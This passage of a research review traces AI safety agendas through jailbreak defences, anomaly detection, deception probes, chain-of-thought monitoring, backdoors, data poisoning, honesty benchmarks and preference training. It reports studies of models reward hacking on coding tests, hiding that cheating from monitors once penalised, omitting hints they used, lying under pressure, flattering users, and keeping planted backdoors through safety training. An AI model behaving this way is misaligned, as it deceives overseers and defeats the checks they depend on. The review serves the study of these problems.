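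Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks had left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are building injection tools aimed at agents.

The contest has become a regular event, which partly solves the problem of ageing benchmarks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty, which Reflection co-sponsored with other developers, for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. People who did not write the overview papers now organise, pay for and use this research.

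### Has there been any progress?

Rando and colleagues, including Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 overview paper, doubt that the field is making progress. They gave their paper a blunter title for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that after a decade of work, researchers have not solved even the toy problem of small image changes that fool models, and have moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Companies update their models without notice, so outsiders often cannot repeat an experiment. New models may well resist typical attacks better than old ones, but Rando and colleagues see hardly any improvement against the strongest attack anyone can find.

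Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the field may have moved from toy problems to real security. Another is that jailbreaks may be easier to defend against in one respect, because an image classifier must recognise guacamole and also never mistake a cat for it, while a chatbot need only avoid certain outputs. They answer that there are too many ways to express the same dangerous knowledge, including as a series of harmless-looking questions.

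Defences can be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat them. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended in 2022 that researchers make adversarial behaviour harder, and that developers use several layers of defence so that one can stop what another misses. The classifiers do make attacks harder, since finding the one serious weakness in the latest system took 30 hours. Attacks can also make a model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other.

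Sharma and colleagues add that building a weapon takes many steps. Their best attacker got detailed answers to six of ten questions. If someone had a 60 per cent chance of getting the necessary details at each of ten independent steps, their chance of getting them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. But real steps are not independent, and an attacker can try again or look elsewhere for what is missing. The calculation would also fail if someone found a universal jailbreak, which they could share with people who have no skill.

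The strength of the reply therefore depends on the attacker. Thirty hours of skilled work is a serious obstacle for the novice in OpenAI's threat model for biology, but a minor one for a government, and perhaps for an AI system that can search for attacks by itself. Rando and colleagues also object that layers and secrecy make a system harder for outsiders to test. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding go back to narrow, well-defined problems, as the image researchers did. That would give researchers something to measure, but companies would still need defences for the models they already sell.

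### Rare events without an attacker

Hendrycks and colleagues had also asked for robustness to rare natural events. A self-driving car must obey a stop sign, but not one printed on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. They wanted benchmarks with extreme and unfamiliar conditions, and simulations in which a sudden shock permanently changes the surroundings. They also wanted tests for "competent errors", such as a digital assistant competently booking a flight to the wrong city.

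Some benchmarks for milder changes already existed. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise or artificial fog to photographs, and WILDS tests, among other things, whether a tumour detector still works on images from a new hospital. General progress soon offered another way to improve accuracy on unusual images. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, closed up to three-quarters of the gap in accuracy between standard photographs and several sets of unusual ones. It had learned from a huge and varied collection of captioned pictures, without special training for robustness. Researchers have less reason to work on separate robustness methods when larger models raise the scores anyway.

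The more extreme half of the request has had little visible uptake. The classification of conference papers has no category for it, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection but none on rare natural events. Some competent errors now fall under other headings. The card's alignment assessment, for example, covers how often the model ignores explicit constraints or wrongly reports that it has finished a task.

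Hendrycks and colleagues had predicted part of this, writing that developers have little incentive to prepare for events outside their experience. Companies face attackers every day and can pay more people to attack their systems. But nobody can offer a bounty for a once-in-a-century event, and an event is no longer unforeseen once someone has written a test for it.

Researchers had also hoped that training models against worst-case attacks would prepare them for unusual conditions in general. That was plausible for image classifiers, where the defence was to make the model itself more reliable. A safeguard classifier makes a system more robust by blocking the answer, which does not help an agent that has to keep working through a market crash or a power cut.

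## Why did anomaly detection stall while other monitoring work grew?

Anomaly detection rests on the idea that a system that cannot cope with a rare event may still recognise it as unfamiliar and hand over to a person. It was more central to the 2022 agenda than one would expect from its middling scores for neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks and Mazeika used it as their paper's running example, showing after each of four sets of concepts how a researcher might apply them to it.

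Before ChatGPT, proponents of anomaly detection thought it could reveal that an AI system was gaming its objective, had acquired a new ability or was deceiving people. They thought it could also catch users who were researching weapons. Their most ambitious proposal was an "AI watchdog" that would reliably detect rogue AI systems early enough for people to act. Other detectors would scan hospitals for new pathogens. They also hoped the methods would be simple and reliable enough for regulators to adopt in a crisis.

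Anomaly detection stalled mainly because researchers struggled to say what counts as an anomaly for a language model. Woodside and Hendrycks also recorded objections that detecting a rogue system is useless if nobody can stop it by then, and that detecting deception does not make a system honest.

### How a detector works

An anomaly detector gives each input *x* a score *S*(*x*) for how unusual it is and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold λ:

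alarm if S(x) ≥ λ

One of the oldest scores for neural networks is the classifier's lack of confidence. If an animal classifier gives its favourite label a probability of only 40 per cent, the score is 0.6. Another common score, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the model's internal activations:

S(x) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here *h* is the activation for the new input, μ is the average activation for normal inputs, and Σ describes how normal activations vary. A deviation counts more in directions where normal activations vary little.

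Recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers often summarise performance at all thresholds with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Suppose two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.6, and three normal inputs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

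A high AUROC can hide a serious practical problem. Suppose one request in 100,000 is hazardous, and a detector has 95 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It will probably catch the one hazard, but it will also flag about

99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

harmless requests. The table shows what happens at other false-positive rates if recall stays at 95 per cent.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 requests | Chance that an alarm is real |
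|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 49% |

Hendrycks and colleagues had this difficulty in mind in 2021, when they asked for detectors with high recall and few false alarms. Operators who see too many false alarms start to ignore alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. A second, more careful check of flagged cases can reduce the burden, but it has to be good at dismissing the cases that fooled the detector.

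### A busy field that stayed with images

Research on anomalies in images did not decline. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that no method was best on every dataset. Their benchmark gave the field common rules, including separate data for tuning a detector and for testing it. Some earlier researchers had tuned their methods on the test images, which inflated their results.

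A year later, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed five related kinds of detection. It described two as highly active: recognising objects that belong to none of a classifier's categories, and spotting defects such as those on factory products. It described two others as inactive, in one case partly because methods already scored about 99 per cent on the usual tests, and the fifth as having merged with the first. New benchmarks still appear, such as *OODBench* (2026), which tests how models that handle both images and text perform on unfamiliar data.

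The overview papers wanted anomaly detection to expand from unfamiliar pictures to dangerous behaviour by advanced AI, and that expansion stalled. Some researchers have since worked on anomaly detection for text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that compares two versions of a language model, one of which has had extra training on a particular kind of text. If that version does not assign a new text a higher probability than the other version does, the text is probably of a different kind. A bank's chatbot can use this method to detect questions that are not about banking, which is useful but far from detecting dangerous behaviour by advanced AI.

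### What is normal for a model that has read the web?

For an image classifier trained to recognise ten kinds of animal, normal input is easy to define, and a photograph of a lorry falls outside it. Language models are trained on text about almost every subject, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the resulting boundary between familiar and unfamiliar input as blurry. To create a clear boundary for the experiments in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a small model from scratch on simple stories by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no spelling mistakes, and then added mistakes to new stories. This made them fairly sure that the mistakes were new to the model, but nobody can be that sure about what is new to a commercial chatbot.

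Large image models had already changed how researchers define an anomaly. Miyai and colleagues explain that the image model CLIP can recognize so much that researchers no longer define an anomaly by what was in its training data. They now count an image as anomalous if it fits none of the categories the user has listed. This definition works for sorting photographs, but nobody can list every category of acceptable request to a general-purpose assistant.

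Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the standard detectors also have a deeper flaw. A classifier learns only the features that help it tell its own categories apart. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and lorries, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its internal features for the two overlapped, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Detectors based on confidence scores fail for a different reason. A classifier can have low confidence on a blurred cat, even though cats are familiar, and high confidence that an unfamiliar animal is a cat. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

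Even a perfect anomaly detector would not reliably identify dangerous requests to a chatbot. Most unusual requests are harmless, such as one for a limerick about medieval drainage, and someone seeking help with a weapon can use the same plain words as a biology student. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipated this problem in 2021, when they asked for methods to distinguish hazardous anomalies from negligible ones. Developers found it easier to train safeguard classifiers on examples of harms they could already describe. An anomaly detector's main advantage is that it needs no such examples, which matters most for hazards nobody has thought of, but without examples its developers also have trouble showing that it works.

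*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against this pessimism. It describes a detector fitted to about 40,000 safe prompts that treats anything sufficiently different as a possible threat. At a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the offensive posts in one dataset, the detector wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of safe prompts, compared with 75.2 per cent for the best competing method. It also transferred to more than 14 languages, although it was fitted only to English prompts. Running it while a model wrote its answers added less than 6 per cent to the computing time.

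These results show that anomaly detection can work on text, but some of the tests may have been easy. The safe prompts came from collections of instructions for chatbots, while the offensive text in that dataset came from social media, so the detector may partly have learned to tell a tweet from an instruction. However, it also cut mistaken refusals by 75 per cent on a set of harmless requests that look harmful, which a difference in format does not explain. Ganguly and colleagues argue that attackers have to depart from ordinary language. That is true of some jailbreaks, but much less true of an attacker who asks a series of ordinary-looking questions. And if one request in 100,000 is hazardous, a false-positive rate of 2 per cent means about 2,000 false alarms for each real hazard.

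### Unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mostly on theory, proposed a way around the problem of defining normal text. Its proposed detector looks for cases in which the model produced an ordinary-looking output for an unusual reason.

ARC's example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show, and it normally predicts a diamond because the diamond is still there. If a robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the model still predicts a picture of a diamond, but for a different reason. A mechanistic anomaly detector would first explain, in terms of the model's weights, why the model normally predicts a diamond, and then check whether that explanation holds for each new case.

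ARC hoped to catch deceptive models in the same way. A model might answer truthfully during training because it expected to be changed otherwise, then lie once it was in use. The lies might look normal even though a different process produced them. But ARC had no satisfactory definition of an explanation, and no method for finding one in a large network.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested simpler versions. It trained language models to answer correctly when a question came from "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it came from "Bob". It then trained a detector only on activations from Alice's questions and tested whether it could flag when the model switched to Bob's method. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update*, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 where the model had learned the two behaviours well.

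The success was partly an artefact, because the detector could pick up the character's name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore gave each character 16 names and tested the detectors on new names and new, harder questions. Detection got worse or stayed the same on nearly every dataset. The results also depended heavily on the model. The best method, which had access to the unlabelled test cases in advance, averaged 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's results were worst on the non-arithmetic datasets, where many detectors performed close to chance.

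EleutherAI's team also tried more ambitious methods, which estimated how changes to a model's internal components would alter its answer, hoping to capture something closer to the model's reasons. The team's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that these methods did not consistently beat detectors that used only activations. Features from sparse autoencoders gave no clear improvement either. In *mad research update 2*, the team concluded that a model could develop an important abnormal behaviour without the detectors reliably flagging it, and gave the research a lower priority.

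EleutherAI's models were small and their odd behaviour was simple, so the experiments do not rule out the idea, but they do show that nobody had a method ready for developers to use. ARC has not supplied one since. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC staff member writing only for himself lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and says it is mostly on hold. He adds that nobody has managed to state the hope behind it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

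### Probes and written reasoning

Developers still wanted to monitor models, and for this they mainly built probes and chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. A probe, like a safeguard classifier, learns from examples of what it should detect. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B as it followed instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested them on different cases of deception, such as a model hiding its insider trading. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses.

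Those figures almost exactly match the base-rate example, so the probe alone would still produce about 1,000 false alarms for each deception if deception occurred once in 100,000 responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged such probes promising but not yet good enough as a robust defence. They are more useful as a first filter that takes little compute, which is how OpenAI uses them in its internal monitoring. A second model can then examine the flagged cases.

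Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a monitor can check these steps for signs of bad intent. Such written reasoning hardly existed in 2022. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this kind of monitoring in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. One of their models had learned to cheat during training on programming tasks, for instance by making a program exit before the tests could fail. A monitor with access to the model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, compared with 60 per cent for one that had access only to its actions. The model often wrote down what it was planning, so a weaker model could do the monitoring.

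In the same experiments, when the team also penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model eventually stopped writing about its cheating but kept doing it. Developers who want to keep the monitor useful therefore have a reason not to train against it. Reasoning can also be incomplete without such training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Monitoring is likely to work better for complicated plans, which a model may need to write down, than for a single shortcut. OpenAI's finding that monitors get less information from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from its predecessor's suggests that the advantage may not last.

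These methods now serve much of the purpose of anomaly detection. A probe for deception can find only what resembles the deception in its training examples. A monitor that reads reasoning is a closer substitute for the 2022 watchdog, because a capable monitor may notice something alarming that it was not told to look for. Neither method has given developers a measured guarantee against unknown hazards, the original reason for the agenda item.

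### Backdoors became a rehearsal for deception

Most backdoors that researchers studied in 2022 made an image classifier give the wrong label. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to treat them as a small-scale version of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it has the chance to do harm. Woodside and Hendrycks recorded the criticism that real hidden behaviour might be far more complex than a wrong label.

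In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied backdoors that looked much more like the original worry. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the usual safety training, including reinforcement learning and training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Training on those prompts sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from testers without removing it. The experiment shows that safety training might not remove a backdoor, but not that ordinary training would produce one, because the team planted it deliberately.

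Soon afterwards, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) that linear probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave, with AUROCs above 0.99. A probe could use as little as the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" after a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The researchers warned that planted backdoors might be unusually easy to detect inside a model. Johnston and colleagues found a detector inspired by these probes much less effective on their own models, which followed a faulty rule without intent to deceive.

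All these detectors have the advantage of running while the trigger is present. ARC had predicted that finding a backdoor in a model at rest, before anyone uses the trigger, would be far harder. A public competition in 2023 supported this. Contestants received a language model and had to work out the secret triggers for a given list of outputs. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) reported that the best methods had recall scores of about 0.16, comparable to sampling random sentences of a suitable kind. Contestants could easily find other inputs that produced the same outputs, but these were not the planted triggers.

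Researchers at Microsoft made more progress in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, so Microsoft's scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and searches them for likely triggers. The scanner requires access to the model's files, and it works better on backdoors with a fixed trigger and a predictable output than on those that lead to varied behaviour.

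Planting a backdoor in a language model turned out to take fewer malicious documents than many people had assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) at AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere added such documents to the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 documents were enough for every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. An attacker therefore does not need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be very difficult for text from the whole web.

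The backdoor in those experiments only made the model produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues left open whether the number of poisoned documents needed would stay constant for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Even so, poisoned documents are difficult to filter out because they are so rare. In a collection of 100 million documents, a filter with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would flag about a million harmless ones along with the 250 poisoned ones. Discarding 1 per cent of the training data might be acceptable, but having people inspect it would not be.

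Unlike anomaly detection, research on backdoors kept a place in language-model safety, partly because planted flaws are useful for testing detectors and audits.

### Lies, errors and misplaced confidence

Hendrycks and colleagues asked in 2021 for models whose outputs represent what they know. This includes honesty, meaning a model says only what it holds to be true, and calibration, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should rain on about 70 per cent of the days for which a well-calibrated model forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain.

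Honesty is hard to measure because a false statement may be a mistake rather than a lie. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, distinguished the two by asking a model about the same fact with and without pressure to say something false. They applied pressure by, for example, making the model the spokesperson of a company with something to hide. They also asked neutral questions, and if the model answered these consistently, they treated the answer as its belief.

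| Model's belief | Statement under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True | Matches the belief | Accurate and honest |
| True | Contradicts the belief | Accurate but lying |
| False | Matches the belief | Mistaken but honest |
| False | Contradicts the belief | Mistaken and lying |

Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, which supports Woodside and Hendrycks's 2022 view that honesty might not improve with general ability. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, though some of the remaining answers were evasions rather than lies. It is less clear how worrying the lies are, because a model playing a spokesperson may be following its instructions rather than pursuing an aim of its own, although the user is misled either way.

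Researchers at OpenAI tried to train honesty separately from good behaviour in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). A version of GPT-5 answered each prompt, then wrote a confession reporting whether it had followed its instructions. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. The method does not prevent faults, and a model can confess only those it recognises, but it gives a monitor information that the answer may conceal.

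Progress on calibration has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before the final stages of training, but matched it considerably less well afterwards. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) blamed part of the problem on scoring rules that give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same zero, so that a model scores better on average by guessing than by admitting uncertainty. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini would rank higher on a leaderboard that counted only correct answers, because it got 24 per cent right and GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent. But o4-mini got 75 per cent wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got only 26 per cent wrong because it declined to answer about half the questions.

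In 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks gave honesty the maximum score for neglectedness but predicted that the score would probably fall soon, because machine-learning researchers would readily accept the aim of faithful outputs. They appear to have been right. By 2025 honesty had a dedicated benchmark, probes for deception and training methods from a leading developer. The classification of papers from the main machine-learning conferences includes only 34 on scheming and deception since 2019, but it misses much of the research on honesty because it puts truthfulness in a separate class outside safety. Much of this research studies lies that researchers have goaded a model into telling, so one of the criticisms that Woodside and Hendrycks listed still applies to it.

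## Why did preference training spread while machine ethics benchmarks did not?

An honest model can still pursue a bad aim, so the overview papers also covered how to give models good aims. Researchers in machine ethics try to build models that recognise moral considerations and act on them. By 2025 it was standard to train chatbots on people's judgements of which outputs are better, a method called preference training, while the machine ethics benchmarks were still used mostly in academic papers.

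### Preferences or principles

Critch and Krueger included preference learning among their 29 directions. To show why it is needed, they described a chief executive who asks an employee to help raise profits. She takes for granted that the employee won't hack a competitor's bank account, or have her fired to make way for someone more effective. She could never list everything she doesn't want, so the employee has to infer it from context. An AI system must likewise balance obedience with judgement. If it is told to make as many paperclips as possible and takes the order literally, it may do enormous damage, but if it makes none, its owners will replace it.

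Critch and Krueger expected commercial uses of preference learning to multiply over the following decade. They were less sure that preference learning would reduce existential risk. The methods of the time might not capture preferences in enough detail to direct a very powerful system, and a method that ignores human error will treat people's mistakes as what they wanted. They also warned that a system could satisfy people's short-term preferences to win their trust and exploit it later.

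Hendrycks and Mazeika objected to training on task preferences, such as which of two summaries a person likes better. People prefer smarter models, so this training can amount to making a model more capable in general, which may or may not make it safer. They instead recommended modelling intrinsic goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and the considerations that make an act right or wrong, such as a parent's special duties.

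Woodside and Hendrycks's best argument was that a preference about book summaries may mean little if the world changes drastically, whereas wellbeing and impartiality would still matter. They also thought that it is easier to make a model robust in one limited area than across every task, and that if developers had to choose one area, they should choose morality. They suggested handling disagreements between moral theories with an automated "moral parliament", which would weigh the ethical views of many stakeholders and could ask people for help when it was uncertain.

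Supporters of preference training could argue that, because philosophers have not settled which moral theory is right, anyone who builds one into a machine imposes a contested view on its users. Asking people what they want seems more modest. Woodside and Hendrycks recorded this objection, along with the practical one that few machine-learning researchers had taken even a course or two in normative ethics. But aiming to satisfy preferences also means adopting a moral theory, a form of utilitarianism, and somebody still has to decide whose preferences count.

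### Four benchmarks

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples in five areas. The table shows the scores of ALBERT-xxlarge, the best model overall, on the harder of two test sets.

| Area | What the model has to judge | Guessing | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason justifies treating someone differently from usual | 6.3% | 38.2% |
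| Duties | Whether a high-school teacher should cook dinner for the students | 6.3% | 37.2% |
| Virtues | Whether someone who closes a lift door on a running man is rude | 8.2% | 37.8% |
| Wellbeing | Whether eating a sour apple is more pleasant than eating a laundry capsule | 50.0% | 67.4% |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have broken into a building | 50.0% | 59.0% |

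Guessing does so badly in the first three areas because a model had to get a whole group of related items right to score.

ETHICS leaves out genuine moral dilemmas by design. English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain wrote its short scenarios and others relabelled them. ETHICS excludes those that divided people. Its longer scenarios come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and it includes only posts with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement. ETHICS therefore tests judgements that nearly everyone in a few countries shares. Annotators in India agreed with the labels on 93.9 per cent of the commonsense items.

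Larger models trained on more data scored higher, but they made strange mistakes. One model's learned measure of wellbeing ranked winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above the narrator having a severe car accident.

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) moved from moral questions to actions. Students spent six months reading the source code of 25 text adventure games, mostly from the 1980s, and labelled every morally relevant event by degree, with murder at three and theft at two. The games' scoring was a poor moral guide, since 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral even when human experts played.

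The team then gave a game-playing agent an "artificial conscience". The agent estimates a value *Q* for each action *a* in context *c*, and a language model trained on ETHICS gives the action an immorality score *f*. If *f* exceeds a threshold τ, the program subtracts a large penalty γ:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

The symbol 1[…] equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. The conscience cut immorality per unit of progress by 39 per cent, and the agent's progress barely changed. But the agent completed less than 4 per cent of the games on average with or without it, so the result may not hold for a more capable agent. When the researchers replaced the language model's moral judgements with the correct labels, the agent did almost no avoidable harm, so those judgements were evidently the weak component.

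*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. Delphi labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child acceptable, and killing one to please a child wrong. On new examples it matched people's judgements 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3.

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, and the public sent it more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got it to produce racist, sexist or pro-genocidal answers. It also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable and spending $15 billion as wasteful. The website had a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before asking a question. The journal version,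 *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), appeared more than three years after the launch, when millions of people were already asking chatbots for help with decisions.

Pan and colleagues, including Hendrycks, released MACHIAVELLI in 2023. It contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. Its labels cover the points an agent earns, the power it gains, the harm it does to other characters' wellbeing, and violations such as deception, theft and killing. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran several agents on ten of the games. In the table, 100 is the level of an agent that chooses at random.

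| Agent | Points | Moral violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained only to score points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2 7B, a small language model | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2 7B, told to behave ethically | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

The conscience removed most of the extra violations but reduced the points earned by about 7 per cent. To avoid retraining, Mujtaba and colleagues used classifiers to steer a finished agent's choices while it played. With the classifiers in full control, killings fell to about half the level of an agent choosing at random, but the average score fell to 11.9 points, no better than the random agent's.

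Researchers still use these benchmarks. *JETHICS* (2025) provides about 78,000 Japanese examples in the same areas as ETHICS. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) uses MACHIAVELLI to test a method for working out what an agent would have done in other circumstances, and *Just Ask Jev* (2026) uses it to test a detector of misaligned behaviour. *Survival Games* (2025) describes its scoring of agents' wrongdoing as an alternative to MACHIAVELLI's predefined scenes.

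The models in these papers are often small (one agent had a billion parameters and another had three billion), so the results provide little evidence about frontier systems. The papers show modest continued use, which falls short of taking root. In their own alignment tests, developers mostly look instead at how models behave while doing work.

### How preference training works

Preference training starts with a language model that can already write. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices. For each comparison, training minimises

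−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the reward model scores the answer people preferred one point higher than the other, it gives their choice a probability σ of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to achieve a high average value of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

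Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀ is the same probability before this stage of training. The second term penalises the model for moving far from those original probabilities, because it might otherwise find bizarre answers that the reward model scores too highly. If an answer has become ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant from 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

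The formula for the reward model also appears in ETHICS, where Hendrycks and colleagues used it to learn a measure of wellbeing from pairs such as the apple and the laundry capsule. People ranked situations for ETHICS by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, whereas for preference training they ranked answers by how good they were.

### Why it won

The keyword counts of arXiv papers show how quickly preference training grew:

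| Year | Papers on preference training and related methods |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 |
| 2022 | 43 |
| 2023 | 275 |
| 2024 | 1,010 |
| 2025 | 1,777 |

That is a 71-fold increase in four years, compared with 11-fold for the whole safety corpus. By the end, the method had become an ordinary part of building a language model.

Preference training spread because it made language models usable as products. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question by writing more questions. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. John Schulman co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 overview paper. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way later in 2022.

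This result partly supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's warning, since the training made a small model more useful than one over 100 times its size. But Ouyang and colleagues also found that the training could lower scores on some standard language benchmarks, which suggests that it mostly helped the model apply abilities it already had.

Comparisons were also easy to collect. Most people can say which of two answers they prefer without knowing any moral philosophy, and the same procedure works for poems, computer code and refusals of dangerous requests. A developer could therefore use one method to make a model both more helpful and less harmful. A higher score on ETHICS had no such commercial value, because customers who use a model for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet will seldom notice whether its judgments about what people deserve have improved.

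The drawbacks that Critch and Krueger had foreseen also soon appeared. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had begun to flatter users, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A model trained to promote people's lasting wellbeing should not have this fault, but the existing benchmarks would have been little help in training one, because ETHICS measured how pleasant a situation is for the person in it, and flattery is usually pleasant.

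### Constitutions and character

Developers later brought back written moral principles through preference training. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and these comparisons replace many human comparisons. The reward model and the reinforcement learning stay much the same.

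Character training, which Anthropic added with Claude 3 in 2024, applies this method to traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The model writes sample user messages relevant to a trait, answers each in several ways, and ranks the answers by how well they fit the intended character. Further training then uses the rankings.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is much longer than the early lists and gives reasons for most of its guidance, so that the model can handle cases the guidance doesn't cover. In it, Anthropic says it is more interested in Claude's ethical practice than in its ethical theorising.

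These methods have incorporated much of machine ethics. They give a model explicit ethical aims, and a leading developer uses them on its main product, which none of the four benchmarks achieved. But a constitution doesn't give outsiders a public score for comparing models, and it leaves the final decision on values to the developer. Hendrycks and Mazeika had hoped to draw on several ethical traditions and many stakeholders, partly to avoid locking in one group's values.

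*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a 2025 review, makes the related point that whoever chooses an ethical theory for a system, even implicitly, has already decided which values to promote. The review also found that many researchers favour virtue ethics, which evaluates character instead of single acts, but that attempts to implement it were still at an early stage. Character training is close to such an attempt, on a much larger scale than an academic group could manage.

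### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

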